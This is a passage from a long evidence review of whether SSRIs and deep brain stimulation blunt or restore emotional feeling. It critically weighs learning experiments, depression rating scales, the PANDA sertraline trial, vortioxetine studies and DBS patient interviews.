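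Citalopram weakened the response to chocolate in the ventral striatum and part of the orbitofrontal cortex, regions that usually respond to rewards. It also weakened the response to the strawberry stimuli in regions that react to unpleasant things. The constraint theory predicts both effects. Reboxetine, by contrast, strengthened the response to chocolate in one part of the frontal cortex. It also weakened the response to the strawberry taste, though less than citalopram did. This looks more like a corrected negative bias, and it suggests that an antidepressant can weaken responses to unpleasant things without weakening responses to pleasant ones.

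But the volunteers on citalopram rated the chocolate just as pleasant as everyone else did, and wanted it just as much. They also found the strawberry just as unpleasant and showed no difference in mood. McCabe and colleagues think that people may fail to notice modest blunting in themselves. There may also have been no blunting to notice, since a weaker signal in the striatum may not change the experience of eating chocolate. With 15 people in each group and a rating scale from −2 to +2, the study could easily have missed a small change in pleasure. It is good evidence that a week of citalopram can alter how a healthy brain responds to chocolate, but it only weakly supports the idea that people enjoy the chocolate less.

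Langley, Murray and colleagues (2025) also report brain scans of volunteers in *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*. Judging by the trial registration, dates and doses, the 64 people in this paper seem to come from the same experiment as the original 66, so the results are further evidence about the same people and don't count as a replication. In the scanner, the volunteers chose between pairs of pictures. In some pairs, the better picture won money on 70% of turns and the worse one on 30%. In other pairs, the pictures lost money at the same rates.

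People on escitalopram learned more slowly from punishment when they were trying to avoid losses, although only the 90% interval excluded zero (a difference of 0.15, from 0.01 to 0.31). They made about as many correct choices as people on placebo. Reinforcement sensitivity didn't fall. When the volunteers were playing to win, the estimate was slightly higher on escitalopram, and the 95% interval ruled out a drop of more than about 1, though the sensitivity scales of the two games may not be comparable. The drug therefore appeared to reduce sensitivity in one game but not in another in the same people.

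The scans showed a weaker response to feedback in the intraparietal sulcus, a region towards the back of the brain that helps direct attention to valuable things, but only when people were playing to win. The ventral striatum and the other usual reward regions didn't respond differently, so the scans didn't reproduce what McCabe and colleagues had seen with chocolate. Langley and colleagues suggest that the weaker response in the sulcus may lower reinforcement sensitivity, but their own estimate of it in that task doesn't support this. Slower learning from punishment with normal learning from reward fits the negative-bias theory better.

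PsyPost's *Antidepressant escitalopram boosts amygdala activity* describes an experiment in which volunteers took escitalopram for about two weeks. Their right amygdala, a region involved in detecting threats and other emotionally important things, responded more strongly to emotional faces, but their mood didn't change either.

### Studies in which people learned more

*Serotonin modulates asymmetric learning from reward and punishment in healthy human volunteers* (2022), by Michely, Eldar and colleagues, suggests almost the opposite of the negative-bias theory. They gave 66 healthy people citalopram or placebo for a week. On the first and last days, the volunteers played a card game. The computer drew a number from 1 to 9, and they could bet £5 that their own hidden card was higher. Their cards came from three decks, one full of high numbers and another full of low ones, and they had to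 learn which was which from their wins and losses.

By day seven, people on citalopram were learning less from wins and more from losses than people on placebo. This is closer to how depressed people respond than to how they should respond after successful treatment. Only the reduced learning from wins resembles blunting, and the modeling found no evidence that people gave the outcomes themselves less weight. The two groups won about the same amount of money. Michely and colleagues found no drug effect after the first dose, but the difference between day one and day seven wasn't significant, so it is unclear whether the effect took a week to build up.

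In *Beyond negative valence* (2017), Scholl, Kolling and colleagues gave 29 volunteers citalopram or placebo for two weeks. The volunteers then chose between two options that differed in how much money they paid and how much work they required, which was clicking on circles with an awkward trackball mouse. Both amounts drifted over time, so people had to keep learning about them. Citalopram strengthened the brain's prediction-error signals for both money and effort, and people taking it learned about rewards more reliably. It did not change the brain's response to receiving a reward or the volunteers' reports of positive and negative affect. If citalopram had blunted their responses to everything, both prediction-error signals should have been weaker.

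*A specific role for serotonin in overcoming effort cost* describes an eight-week experiment in which healthy people on escitalopram or placebo exerted themselves physically for money, choosing when to work and when to rest. Effort deterred people less on escitalopram, the opposite of what we would expect if the drug caused apathy. The drug barely changed how much the money motivated them.

The largest of these experiments is reported in *Antidepressant drugs have pharmacological- and time-dependent effects on reinforcement learning*, a January 2026 preprint by Berkovitch, Vinckier and colleagues. They randomly assigned 128 healthy people to escitalopram, one of two doses of agomelatine, or placebo. The volunteers played two learning games after three days, two weeks and eight weeks. At eight weeks, people on escitalopram were more accurate than those on placebo in the simpler game, and their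 choices were less random in the harder one, in which the best option changed.

In the softmax rule, lower reinforcement sensitivity makes choices more random, so the two measures are nearly equivalent. Berkovitch and colleagues therefore found roughly the reverse of the Copenhagen result, with the same drug and daily dose. People on agomelatine improved in the same two ways, although in the earlier 24-week trial fewer patients on agomelatine than on escitalopram had felt that their emotions lacked intensity. If less random choice were a sign of livelier feeling, agomelatine should have reduced randomness more than escitalopram did.

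### Dose, duration and task

Some of this disagreement may come from studying different lengths of treatment, since a month on an SSRI is unlikely to have the same effect as one dose. The first dose can lower serotonin in parts of the brain, because the cells that release it detect the excess and fire less. Serotonin levels then rise over the following weeks. In *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions* (2018), Skandali, Rowe and colleagues gave 66 healthy people a single dose of escitalopram or placebo. Those on the drug made more errors while learning which pattern was right (4.6 against 1.8 on average), and more often abandoned the right pattern after misleading negative feedback.

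The main human results look like this, from the shortest treatment to the longest:

| Study | Drug and daily dose | Length | Difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skandali and colleagues | Escitalopram, 20 mg | One dose | More early errors, more switching after misleading feedback |
| McCabe and colleagues | Citalopram, 20 mg | 7 days | Weaker brain responses to pleasant and unpleasant stimuli |
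| Michely and colleagues | Citalopram, 20 mg | 7 days | Less learning from wins, more from losses |
| Scholl and colleagues | Citalopram, 20 mg | 14 days | Stronger learning signals for money and effort |
| Langley and colleagues, touchscreen game | Escitalopram, 20 mg | About 26 days | Lower reinforcement sensitivity |
| Langley and colleagues, scanner game | Escitalopram, 20 mg | About 26 days | Less learning from losses, sensitivity unchanged |
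| Berkovitch and colleagues | Escitalopram, 20 mg | 8 weeks | Better accuracy, less random choice |

Skandali and colleagues treat 20 mg of escitalopram as equivalent to 40 mg of citalopram, so the three citalopram experiments used about half the effective dose of the others, though the doses look similar. This difference could help explain why Scholl's volunteers learned better while the Copenhagen volunteers lost sensitivity, but it can't explain why the Copenhagen results conflict with those of the eight-week study.

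Rats allow a more systematic test of dose and duration. Luo, Kanen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparable roles for serotonin in rats and humans*, fitted the same kind of model to several experiments with citalopram. One large dose slightly raised the rats' reinforcement sensitivity. A week at a moderate dose left it unchanged, and five more days at a much higher dose lowered it. The rats with lower sensitivity also learned faster from both rewards and punishments, and kept up with more swaps between the good and bad options, so lower reinforcement sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that an animal copes less well.

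Luo and colleagues also modelled the choices of Skandali's volunteers and found lower sensitivity after a single dose, though only an 80% interval excluded zero. They call it paradoxical that one dose and several weeks of treatment had similar effects, since the two probably change serotonin in opposite directions.

Sensitivity may fall over the first month and recover by the second, but that would poorly explain the flatness reported by the Oxford patients, who had typically been on their drug for almost two years. Differences between the games may matter more. In the Copenhagen touchscreen game, the feedback was a word telling people whether they were right or wrong. When the same volunteers played for money in the scanner, their sensitivity was unchanged, as was that of Michely's gamblers. If SSRIs made rewards matter less, real money seems a better test of that than the word "correct".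 The results could also differ by chance, because each experiment had at most a few dozen people on an SSRI and the intervals were often wide. On this evidence, an SSRI can probably change how healthy people learn, but nobody can yet predict the direction of the change with much confidence.

### Whether choices reveal feelings

Reinforcement sensitivity may be related to blunting, because a person whose wins and losses had lost some of their emotional force could well appear in the model to have lower sensitivity. Suppose every reward comes to matter half as much to someone, so that the values in the earlier example fall from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1. With sensitivity still at 5, that person chooses the better option about 82% of the time. Someone whose values stay at 0.8 and 0.2 but whose sensitivity falls to 2.5 chooses it equally often. The parameter also covers rewards and punishments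 together, much as blunting covers pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

A player who cares less about winning can make the same choices as one who cares as much as ever but plays more loosely, so the choices alone can't show which is which. A bored or distracted player would also look less sensitive. Luo and colleagues mention the possible link with blunting, but they also point out that low sensitivity can mean exploration, where a player occasionally tries the worse option to check whether it has improved. That is reasonable in a game where the patterns swap without warning.

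People can also choose well while feeling little. The Oxford patient whose response to her friend's stroke was purely logical would probably have done fine in a card game. Other people might be deeply upset by a loss and still make poor bets. The volunteer experiments don't clearly show that feelings and the quality of choices change together, since people's choices or brain responses changed while their reported moods mostly stayed the same. However, a mood questionnaire might miss blunting.

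A more direct test would measure blunting and learning in the same volunteers, and Servier, the maker of agomelatine, has funded a trial designed to do this. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of the effect of agomelatine and escitalopram on emotions and motivation* (2011), a public trial registry entry, lists Guy Goodwin as the contact. The plan was to give healthy volunteers the ODQ at the start, at two and eight weeks, and at the end, along with tests of motivation and of sensitivity to reward and punishment. Health Research Authority's *Antidepressant effects on emotion and motivation in healthy volunteers*, a summary from the British body that oversees such research, lists a planned 128 participants and the same drugs and doses as Berkovitch and colleagues' experiment. It is almost certainly the same trial, and it finished in May 2013.

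Berkovitch and colleagues' abstract covers only the learning games. The trial's blunting scores would be more informative about how SSRIs affect feeling than the learning results, because they measure blunting directly and can be compared with a placebo group's. Comparing each person's change on the ODQ with their change in sensitivity would also show whether the people whose choices become more random are the ones who feel less.

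## What depression scores in drug trials leave out

Most antidepressant trials don't use the ODQ or any other measure of blunting. In *What is important in being cured from depression?*, Demyttenaere, Donneau and colleagues (2014) point out that regulators consistently ask for results on the Hamilton scale or the MADRS. To get a drug approved, a company therefore mainly has to show that it lowers the average total score more than placebo does.

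The ten items on the MADRS were chosen from a 65-item psychiatric scale because they changed most while patients took one of four antidepressants. This made the MADRS sensitive to improvement on a drug, but a feeling that those four drugs left unchanged was unlikely to be included.

### Raising the dose when the score stays high

Some trials also use the score to set the dose. *Why Do Some Depressed Outpatients Who Are in Remission* (Zimmerman, Martinez and colleagues, 2012) describes one, CO-MED, which tested antidepressant combinations. Patients filled in the Quick Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology, which covers nine symptoms and runs from 0 to 27. Doctors raised the dose after four weeks if the total was above 5, and again two weeks later if it still was, as long as the patient could tolerate it. Patients in remission stayed on the same dose.

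Suppose escitalopram has relieved a man's sadness and guilt but has also blunted him, so that he no longer cares about his friends or his garden. He scores 3 for loss of interest, 2 for poor sleep and 1 for low energy. His total is 6, so his doctor correctly follows the CO-MED rule and raises the dose of the drug that is causing his loss of interest. If the higher dose blunts him further, his interest score stays at 3 and his total stays above 5, so two weeks later his doctor follows the rule and raises the dose again.

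Nobody knows how often this happens. Raising the dose is often a sensible response to a high score, because a patient with real leftover depression may need more of the drug. *A mega-analysis of fixed-dose trials reveals dose-dependency and a rapid onset* (Hieronymus, Nilsson and Eriksson, 2016) pooled company trials of citalopram, paroxetine and sertraline and found that the antidepressant effect depended on the dose. According to *Optimizing the diagnosis and treatment of depression in primary care*, doctors who want to control blunting often consider a lower dose or a different drug. But they have to recognise it first, and many of the blunted patients in the Japanese survey hadn't mentioned it.

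Zimmerman and his colleagues support using scales to guide treatment, but they reject the idea that doctors should change treatment whenever a symptom score is above the cut-off and leave it alone whenever the score is below. They give the example of a patient with almost no symptoms who might benefit from a change of drug because the remaining tiredness and poor concentration interfere with work.

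### Numb patients who count as recovered

Many studies count a PHQ-9 total below 5 as remission. A woman who has had little interest or pleasure in doing things nearly every day for two weeks scores 3 on that item, the maximum. If she scores 0 on the other eight items, her total is 3 and she counts as in remission.

A common cut-off for remission on the MADRS is a total score of 10, and the item for inability to feel has a maximum score of 6. Demyttenaere and colleagues describe the upper end of that item as emotional paralysis, in which a person can't feel anger, grief or pleasure. A man in that state with no other symptoms would score at most 6 and would therefore count as in remission.

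Blunting could even help someone reach remission. Suppose a clinician gives a patient 3 points on each of the two sadness items, 3 for tension, 2 for pessimism and 2 for inability to feel, a total of 13. A drug then dulls all his emotions. The sadness, tension and pessimism items drop to 1 point each, while inability to feel rises to 5. His total is now 9, which counts as remission, although he is much more numb than before.

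These are extreme cases, and few real patients have one severe symptom and nothing else. The scales also measure more than negative affect. The PHQ-9, the MADRS and the HAD scale all have items on pleasure or the ability to feel, which researchers can look at separately, as they did in the bupropion trials. Much of the information that the sum score leaves out is therefore already in the trial data. The Hamilton scale is less helpful, because its nearest item, "work and activities", combines loss of interest with tiredness and lower productivity.

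Demyttenaere, Kiekens and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome in depression (I)*, tested whether patients in remission on the Hamilton scale have a normal emotional life. They followed 109 outpatients through eight weeks of antidepressant treatment and compared those who reached remission with healthy people. The patients in remission had normal levels of negative affect, but they had less positive affect and less capacity for pleasure, and found life less meaningful. Only patients with Hamilton scores close to 0 or 1, far below the usual remission cut-off of 7, matched the healthy group on these measures.

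This is direct evidence that a patient can pass the remission test while pleasant feelings are still weak, but it doesn't show that antidepressants weakened them. All the patients were taking one, so there were no unmedicated patients to compare them with, and pleasure may simply have returned more slowly than sadness lifted. The comparison group may also have set a high standard, since 111 of its 149 members were Belgian students.

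### What the PANDA total concealed

A total score can also hide a drug's benefits, as it may have in the PANDA trial of sertraline. Lewis, Duffy and colleagues (2019), in *The clinical effectiveness of sertraline in primary care*, recruited patients from 179 general practices in four British cities. They accepted people with depressive symptoms of any severity if patient and doctor were unsure whether an antidepressant would help, whereas most trials require a diagnosis or a minimum score. They randomly assigned 655 people to sertraline or placebo for up to 12 weeks. The sertraline dose was 50 mg a day for the first week and 100 mg after that. Britain's publicly funded National Institute for Health Research paid for the trial.

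The main outcome, the PHQ-9 total after six weeks, averaged 7.98 on sertraline and 8.76 on placebo. After adjustment for differences at the start, scores were 5% lower on sertraline, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 15% lower to 7% higher, so the trial didn't show that sertraline reduced depression by six weeks. At 12 weeks, scores were 13% lower on sertraline, which Lewis and colleagues call weak evidence of a benefit.

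At six weeks, anxiety scores were 21% lower on sertraline than on placebo, and 59% of patients on sertraline said they felt better than at their previous visit, compared with 46% on placebo. Expectations could explain some of that difference, because 46% of the sertraline group thought they were taking the real drug, compared with 19% of the placebo group. Even so, it was odd that patients on sertraline felt better and less anxious when their total depression scores hardly differed from the placebo group's.

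Piazza, Allegrini and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of sertraline on networks of mood and anxiety symptoms*, reanalyzed the same data one symptom at a time. They merged overlapping questions from PANDA's questionnaires into 21 items and compared the two groups on each. Sertraline did better on most of the emotional symptoms. The largest effects were on self-loathing, feeling bad about oneself, and loss of interest and pleasure, although treatment explained less than 2% of the variation in each.

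They then used network models, which estimate the drug's effect on each symptom while holding the others constant. After two weeks, patients on sertraline were less sad and restless and had fewer suicidal thoughts than similar patients on placebo. They also had worse appetite and libido and felt more tired. By six weeks, they were also sleeping worse, and the effects on sleep and libido were more than twice as large as any emotional benefit.

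A sum score adds up the points for all symptoms, so worse sleep can cancel out reduced sadness. If sertraline lowers the scores for sadness and self-dislike by one point each but raises those for poor sleep and tiredness by the same amount, the total stays the same and the trial finds no effect on depression. Piazza and colleagues suggest that this may have hidden sertraline's early benefits.

However, the PHQ-9 has no question about sex, so worse libido can't have affected PANDA's main result, though it could raise scores on the Beck inventory, which the trial also used. Only sleep, appetite and tiredness could have affected the main result. When Piazza and colleagues compared symptoms one at a time, none of these three differed significantly between the groups, averaged over the three visits. The harm to them became clear only when patients with similar levels of everything else were compared.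 So the side effects probably diluted the benefit in the PHQ-9 total rather than cancelling it. The emotional benefits were also small, which makes them easy to miss in any total.

This problem is worse with the Hamilton scale. Østergaard (2023) argues that its questions on sleep, sex, digestion and bodily anxiety overlap with common side effects, so clinicians may record a side effect as a symptom of depression. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to secondary analysis of the PANDA trial*, the psychiatrist Sameer Jauhar, who has received fees from several drug companies, says such items cause much of the uncertainty about whether antidepressants work.

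### Interest and pleasure on sertraline

On average, patients on sertraline improved more than patients on placebo on the item about interest and pleasure, which should have shown a loss if the drug had caused one over the 12 weeks. In the network models, this benefit appeared only at 12 weeks, when it was the drug's largest. Because PANDA was a randomised trial with a placebo group, this is better evidence about the first three months of treatment than any of the surveys can offer. It counts against the idea that sertraline usually makes depressed people enjoy life less.

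PANDA's dose changes provide further evidence. After six weeks, patients could ask for a higher dose, which meant 150 mg in the sertraline group and an extra capsule in the placebo group. Only 7% of the sertraline group did so, compared with 11% of the placebo group. If sertraline had often caused blunting that patients or doctors mistook for depression, the sertraline group should have had more increases. However, patients made these decisions with a researcher, and PANDA, unlike CO-MED, did not require a higher dose when a patient's score was high.

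An average can also hide people who got worse. If a drug raises interest scores by one point in 40 patients out of 100 and lowers them by one point in 15, the average score still rises by a quarter of a point. PANDA was also too short to show what happens after a year or two on the drug.

The item also doesn't measure the dulling of unpleasant feelings, which is half of blunting. PANDA had no questionnaire like the ODQ, so it can't show whether bad news still upset people who had regained their interest in life. Patients on sertraline reported less sadness, fear and worry, which would happen whether they were recovering or the drug was muting their unpleasant feelings. Piazza and colleagues classify libido as a bodily symptom, but someone who has lost interest in sex has also lost a source of pleasure.

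### What patients mean by recovery

It matters when a depression score leaves out pleasant feelings, because patients seem to want much more than relief from unpleasant ones. *How Should Remission From Depression Be Defined?* (Zimmerman, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2006) asked 535 outpatients in Rhode Island how important 16 factors were in deciding whether someone's depression was in remission. The patients most often chose positive mental health (such as optimism and self-confidence), feeling like their usual self, and getting back to their usual level of functioning. They chose the absence of symptoms almost as often, and the average patient rated about 11 of the 16 factors as very important.

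Demyttenaere and colleagues asked 426 patients in Belgium who were starting antidepressants, and their doctors, to rate how much each of 51 items mattered for being cured. Seven of the patients' top ten items concerned positive affect, compared with four of the doctors'. When the patients answered again after three months, nine of their top ten concerned positive affect, and enjoying life ranked first.

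Those counts probably overstate the gap between patients and doctors. The researchers classed being able to concentrate as positive affect, but classed "little interest or pleasure in doing things", which doctors ranked third, as a depressive symptom. Moving that item to positive affect would raise the doctors' count to five. Patients also rated almost everything highly. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 3.86 for positive affect and 3.66 for depressive symptoms.

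The change over three months fits De las Cuevas's view that what patients need from treatment changes as they recover. The researchers suggest that treatment reduces unpleasant feelings more than it restores pleasant ones, so patients become more aware of what is still missing. They mention incomplete recovery and the side effects of antidepressants as possible reasons, but their survey can't separate the two.

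Many patients whose depression scores indicate remission don't feel recovered. In Zimmerman and colleagues' 2012 study, 140 patients scored 7 or less on the Hamilton scale and said whether they considered themselves in remission. Of these, 63 (45%) said they didn't. The paper's abstract gives this number as 77, but the results show that 77 is the number who did consider themselves in remission.

The 63 who disagreed with their score had less optimism and confidence than the others, which could be a sign of flatness. But 52% of them also had clinically significant anxiety, compared with 12% of the others, and they rated their own depression much higher. Many of them were still in distress that the Hamilton scale had missed or underrated. The study is good evidence that the cut-off is too generous, but weak evidence about blunting. Some of the other 77 may even have been blunted and considered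 that remission.

A group led by Astrid Chevance is seeking agreement on what every depression trial should measure. In an international survey, 1,912 people with depression, along with clinicians and informal caregivers, described in their own words what mattered to them, and the researchers sorted the answers into 64 symptoms and 16 aspects of functioning. The COMET Initiative's *New methods for the development of Core Outcome Set* lists the project as ongoing, with dates from 2018 to 2026. Until a set is agreed, trials can keep using the old total scores. De las Cuevas wants trials to add validated measures of emotional experience.

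### Vortioxetine and blunting as an outcome

Studies of vortioxetine have already measured blunting as an outcome. The drug blocks serotonin reuptake, as SSRIs do, but also acts directly on several serotonin receptors. Some researchers think this spares the dopamine system and so might relieve blunting.

*Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* followed 87 patients whose psychiatrists had prescribed vortioxetine for blunting. Over eight weeks, their average ODQ score fell 11 points, from 77 to 66, well short of the 20 points patients would need to notice a meaningful change on the full questionnaire. Some patients must have improved by more than the average, but 73% were still above the study's threshold for substantial blunting at the end, down from 92%. The paper's discussion makes the result sound better by comparing the 27% of patients who were free of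 blunting at the end with the 92% who had it at the start. The share below the threshold rose from 8% to 27%.

Depression improved over the same eight weeks, with the average PHQ-9 score falling from 13.7 to 9.8. More depressed patients also had more blunting at every visit. Vortioxetine may have reduced blunting directly, or blunting may have eased because depression did. Patients might also have improved without the drug, since doctors tend to change treatment when someone is doing badly. The study had no comparison group, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

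In *Emotional Blunting in Depression in the PREDDICT Clinical Trial*, every patient took vortioxetine. Half also took celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, and the other half took a placebo in its place, so the trial had no placebo comparison for vortioxetine itself. Across the whole group, ODQ scores fell on every subscale over eight weeks, but general reduction didn't fall significantly in either arm alone. Any drug effect probably shows up most in general reduction, so this is slight evidence against the idea that vortioxetine relieves drug-induced blunting. But only 72 patients still had ODQ scores at week eight, and each arm alone may have been too small to show a real change.

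*Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* describes a study of patients who switched to vortioxetine because they still had depressive symptoms and blunting on an earlier antidepressant. Blunting and daily functioning improved together, and a statistical analysis attributed almost two-thirds of the improvement in functioning to the reduction in blunting. That analysis assumes that less blunting led to better functioning. The figures would look similar if people started to feel more because they had gone back to work and were seeing friends again, or if relief from depression improved both blunting and functioning.

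A randomised comparison is especially important in studies that switch patients to a new drug. In the earlier trial of apathetic patients on SSRIs, even those who stayed on the same drug improved, so a vortioxetine study in which everyone switches could find the same improvement even if the new drug made no difference.

Vortioxetine might relieve blunting, so the companies that sell it benefit when doctors see blunting as common, harmful and treatable. One of them, Lundbeck, provided logistical support for the Belgian survey of what patients value and paid for its statistical analysis. Researchers from Lundbeck and from Takeda, which sells the drug in Japan, also worked on the Japanese blunting survey. Company support doesn't make the findings wrong, and there would be much less research on blunting without it, but independent trials would be valuable.

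*The METOD study*, a 2026 protocol, describes another nonrandomized switch to vortioxetine. To enter that phase, patients must have an ODQ score of at least 50 and have responded poorly to an SSRI or SNRI. Because of the second requirement, many will still be depressed, so blunting and depression may again improve together. That requirement also excludes people like the woman who scored 2 on the Beck inventory but felt nothing.

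## Whether deep brain stimulation for depression flattens or restores feeling

The Oxford patients felt flat on a drug that had relieved their depression, whereas people who receive deep brain stimulation for depression are often numb before the operation. *Characterizing the therapeutic response to deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (Crowell, Garlow and colleagues, 2015) describes 30 patients who received implants at Emory University in Atlanta. Before the operation, the patients who later did well typically spoke slowly and in a monotone, and their mood hardly responded to events. Antidepressants had helped them in earlier episodes but then stopped working, and most had also had electroconvulsive therapy. Patients generally stayed on their antidepressants after the operation, so both the illness and the drugs could have contributed to the numbness.

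### What patients feel when the current goes on

The subcallosal cingulate is one of the four main targets researchers have tried. It lies deep in the frontal lobes, near the midline, and tends to be overactive in people with depression. Surgeons aim for the nerve fibres beside it. Patients are awake while a clinician tries each electrode contact, so they can describe what they notice. Many contacts have no noticeable effect, but others bring feelings that patients call "lightness" or "connectedness". Crowell and colleagues found that stimulation mainly relieved a bad mood rather than creating a good one. The bad mood came back soon after the current stopped.

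The other three targets belong to the brain's reward system or connect with it. The ventral capsule and ventral striatum form a single target, where fibres from the frontal lobes pass a region that responds to rewards. Stimulation there can produce a smile, sometimes on only one side of the face, that comes and goes with the current. Crowell and colleagues think this could be a side effect or a reaction to the sudden absence of mental pain. Elation is a known risk at this target. In *Deep brain stimulation of the ventral capsule/ventral striatum for treatment-resistant depression* (2021), Hitti, Cristancho and Yang recorded hypomania, a milder form of mania, in five of eight patients.

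The medial forebrain bundle is a tract of fibres that leads to the frontal lobes and to the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In *A longitudinal study on deep brain stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle*, the patients who later improved became more alert and more ready to talk and make eye contact in response to test stimulation, and they reported more energy and motivation.

Increased energy and interest are hard to mistake for emotional blunting, but a man whose despair lifts during surgery could be feeling every emotion less strongly.

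### The controlled trials

At Emory, 17 of the 30 patients had responded after a year, meaning their Hamilton scores had at least halved, and 11 of these were in remission. But everyone knew the current was on. Controlled trials compare real stimulation with sham stimulation, in which the implanted device delivers no current.

The two largest trials failed. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* (Roet, Boonstra and colleagues, 2020) reports that after six months of cingulate stimulation, 20% of patients had responded, compared with 17% on sham. The sponsor stopped funding the trial. *Analyzing Non-verbal Behavior Throughout Recovery in a Sample of Depressed Patients* (McCall, 2018) notes that 53% had responded after two years, but by then there was no sham group for comparison. A 16-week trial of ventral capsule and striatum stimulation in 30 patients also found no significant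 difference.

A Dutch trial had more success with a nearby target, the lower front part of the internal capsule. Clinicians spent up to a year adjusting the stimulation settings for 25 patients, 10 of whom responded. Sixteen patients then had one period with the current on and another with it off, without knowing which was which. Their Hamilton scores averaged 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off, close to the whole group's average of 22.2 before surgery. According to *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation*, quality of life also improved during active stimulation but not during sham. This is good evidence that stimulation was keeping some people well, although more than half of these 16 patients had already responded to it. About two years after surgery, *Long-term deep brain stimulation of the ventral anterior limb* reported that 8 of the original 25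 were responders.

Without a sham comparison, it is hard to tell whether stimulation caused an improvement. In the medial forebrain bundle study, depression scores fell by 28% in the month after surgery, before stimulation began. The operation itself, hope, and weeks of close attention from a medical team could all have helped. Most of the evidence that DBS restores feeling has the same problem.

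### Faces, videos and symptom scores

These trials measured success with depression scales, not the ODQ, so the evidence on blunting has to come from smaller studies with other methods. For *Deep Brain Stimulation Normalizes Amygdala Responsivity in Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2022), which was part of the Dutch trial, Runia, Bergfeld and colleagues scanned the brains of 11 patients before surgery and again after clinicians had adjusted the stimulation settings. They also scanned 16 healthy people twice. In the scanner, everyone looked at neutral, fearful, happy, angry and sad faces and pressed a button to indicate whether each was male or female.

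Before surgery, the patients' right amygdala responded less to the faces than healthy people's did. At the second scan, the groups no longer differed significantly. The change didn't depend on which emotion a face showed. If the amygdala response reflects feeling, the patients had become more responsive to both pleasant and unpleasant things, which would be the opposite of blunting.

However, the patients' own response didn't rise significantly. The gap narrowed partly because the healthy people's response tended to fall, probably from having seen the task before. The healthy people returned after about five months and the patients after almost fifteen, so the patients had much longer to forget the task. Runia and colleagues adjusted for the time between scans, but that can't do much when the two groups' intervals hardly overlap.

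The blinded phase of the trial provided a better test. Thirteen patients had scans after periods with the current on and off. Their depression was clearly worse with it off (22.5 against 14.9 on the Hamilton scale), but their amygdala response did not differ. Signals between the amygdala and several other regions were stronger after active stimulation. For safety, staff switched off the devices during every scan, which may have hidden some effects. Even a clear rise in the amygdala response would be hard to interpret, because two weeks of escitalopram raised it in the healthy volunteers described by PsyPost without changing their mood. *Deep brain stimulation modulates directional limbic connectivity in major depressive disorder* (Fridgeirsson, Bergfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports other changes in the amygdala's connections after a year of stimulation, but its nine patients came from the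 same trial, and connections measured at rest don't show what patients felt.

A research group in Freiburg showed twelve patients short videos of people talking about neutral or distressing events, once before surgery and once after three months of medial forebrain bundle stimulation. After each video, the patients rated how they felt from −2 to 2. Twelve healthy people also took the test twice. The researchers measured responsiveness as the difference between a person's ratings after neutral and distressing videos. Patients were less responsive than healthy people before surgery, but not significantly less responsive after three months of stimulation.

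Here too, most of the change came from the healthy group, whose responsiveness fell by an average of 0.44 points, while the patients' rose by only 0.10. The effect came mainly from the neutral videos, which left patients feeling less bad than before. That looks more like a negative bias being corrected than a stronger reaction to other people's distress. Patients' compassion for the people in the videos also stayed low. The study had no sham group, and a further test did not establish that patients had become similar to healthy people.

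Runia, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Deep brain stimulation improves symptoms across all dimensions in treatment-resistant depression*, broke down the total depression scores in patients' medical records by symptom group. They had Hamilton scores for 34 patients and MADRS scores for 25, with follow-up of 2 to 15 years. Every group of symptoms improved, including the one that combined low mood with anhedonia, though insomnia and anxiety improved more slowly. If DBS had relieved distress while dulling pleasure, the low mood and anhedonia group should have lagged behind.

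But this group of symptoms combines sadness with loss of pleasure, so a change in one could hide what happened to the other. The study also included only patients whose total scores had fallen by at least 25% at some point, and it had no control group. The records show that patients who improve on DBS tend to improve broadly, but they can't show how often DBS helps or whether it leaves some people emotionally flat.

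### Patients who could cry again

The clearest descriptions of returning feeling come from interviews at Emory, which Davis analysed in the doctoral dissertation *Aspiring to Autonomy* (2023). Davis followed six patients with cingulate implants most closely and gave them pseudonyms. Lance said he had been too numb and depressed to cry before surgery. Afterwards, he wept when his son left at the end of a visit, and told his wife how wonderful it was: "I'm crying, but I'm not depressed." Betty said she had been "a zombie" at her son's wedding a few years before the operation, but cried with joy at her daughter's, a month after stimulation began.

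These accounts are almost the opposite of what the Oxford patients said about SSRIs. Holguín-Lew and Bell's patients lost the ability to cry during treatment, while Lance regained it and was glad to feel sad. The Emory team allowed no medication changes in the first six months of stimulation. If feeling returned while patients were on the same drugs, the drugs alone probably weren't keeping them numb.

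Some patients felt too much at first. Julie cried uncontrollably after hearing a singer on television and couldn't get the song out of her head for three days. She worried that her depression was coming back, although she described it as having "no affect". Before surgery she had felt too little to play her guitar, and now she couldn't play because the music was overwhelming.

Interviews with six patients can't show how common this is, and the patients knew they were receiving treatment. The psychiatrists who interviewed them were also part of the trial team and sometimes told patients that they seemed better. One patient, Toni, replied that she didn't know what they were talking about, but "I'll just take your word for it." Such encouragement could influence how people describe a change they're unsure of. It is less likely to explain why Lance cried when his son left, something he hadn't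 been able to do for two or three years.

### Telling a bad mood from a relapse

In the typical recovery at Emory, according to Crowell and colleagues, relatives notice livelier speech and movement in the first weeks, before patients feel much different. Patients then start to have more emotions, including brief good moods, before they report that the depression has lifted. After 10 to 12 weeks, many enter what the team calls the "rough patch". For about a month they have mood swings, flares of anger and strong reactions to everyday stress. Their depression scores rise, although they generally no longer meet the criteria for major depression.

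The team thinks these patients have to relearn what an ordinary bad mood is like. After years in which feeling bad meant being ill, a woman who is miserable after an argument may assume that the treatment has failed. With practice, she learns that the misery has a cause and will pass. Once the psychiatrists recognised the pattern, they stopped adjusting the stimulation settings during the rough patch and concentrated on psychotherapy, and the mood swings settled.

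McCall tested this explanation in an undergraduate thesis, using videos of 12 Emory patients. She watched eight minutes of an interview from before surgery, from the rough patch and from six months after stimulation began, without knowing which was which, and recorded 42 kinds of non-verbal behaviour. Patients became more reactive and engaged as their Beck depression scores fell, and in the rough patch they behaved more as they did at six months than as they did before surgery. This supports the team's view that the rough patch is different from the original depression. But clinicians had chosen the rough-patch videos by their own impression of the patients, and a patient in an agitated relapse can also look lively on film.

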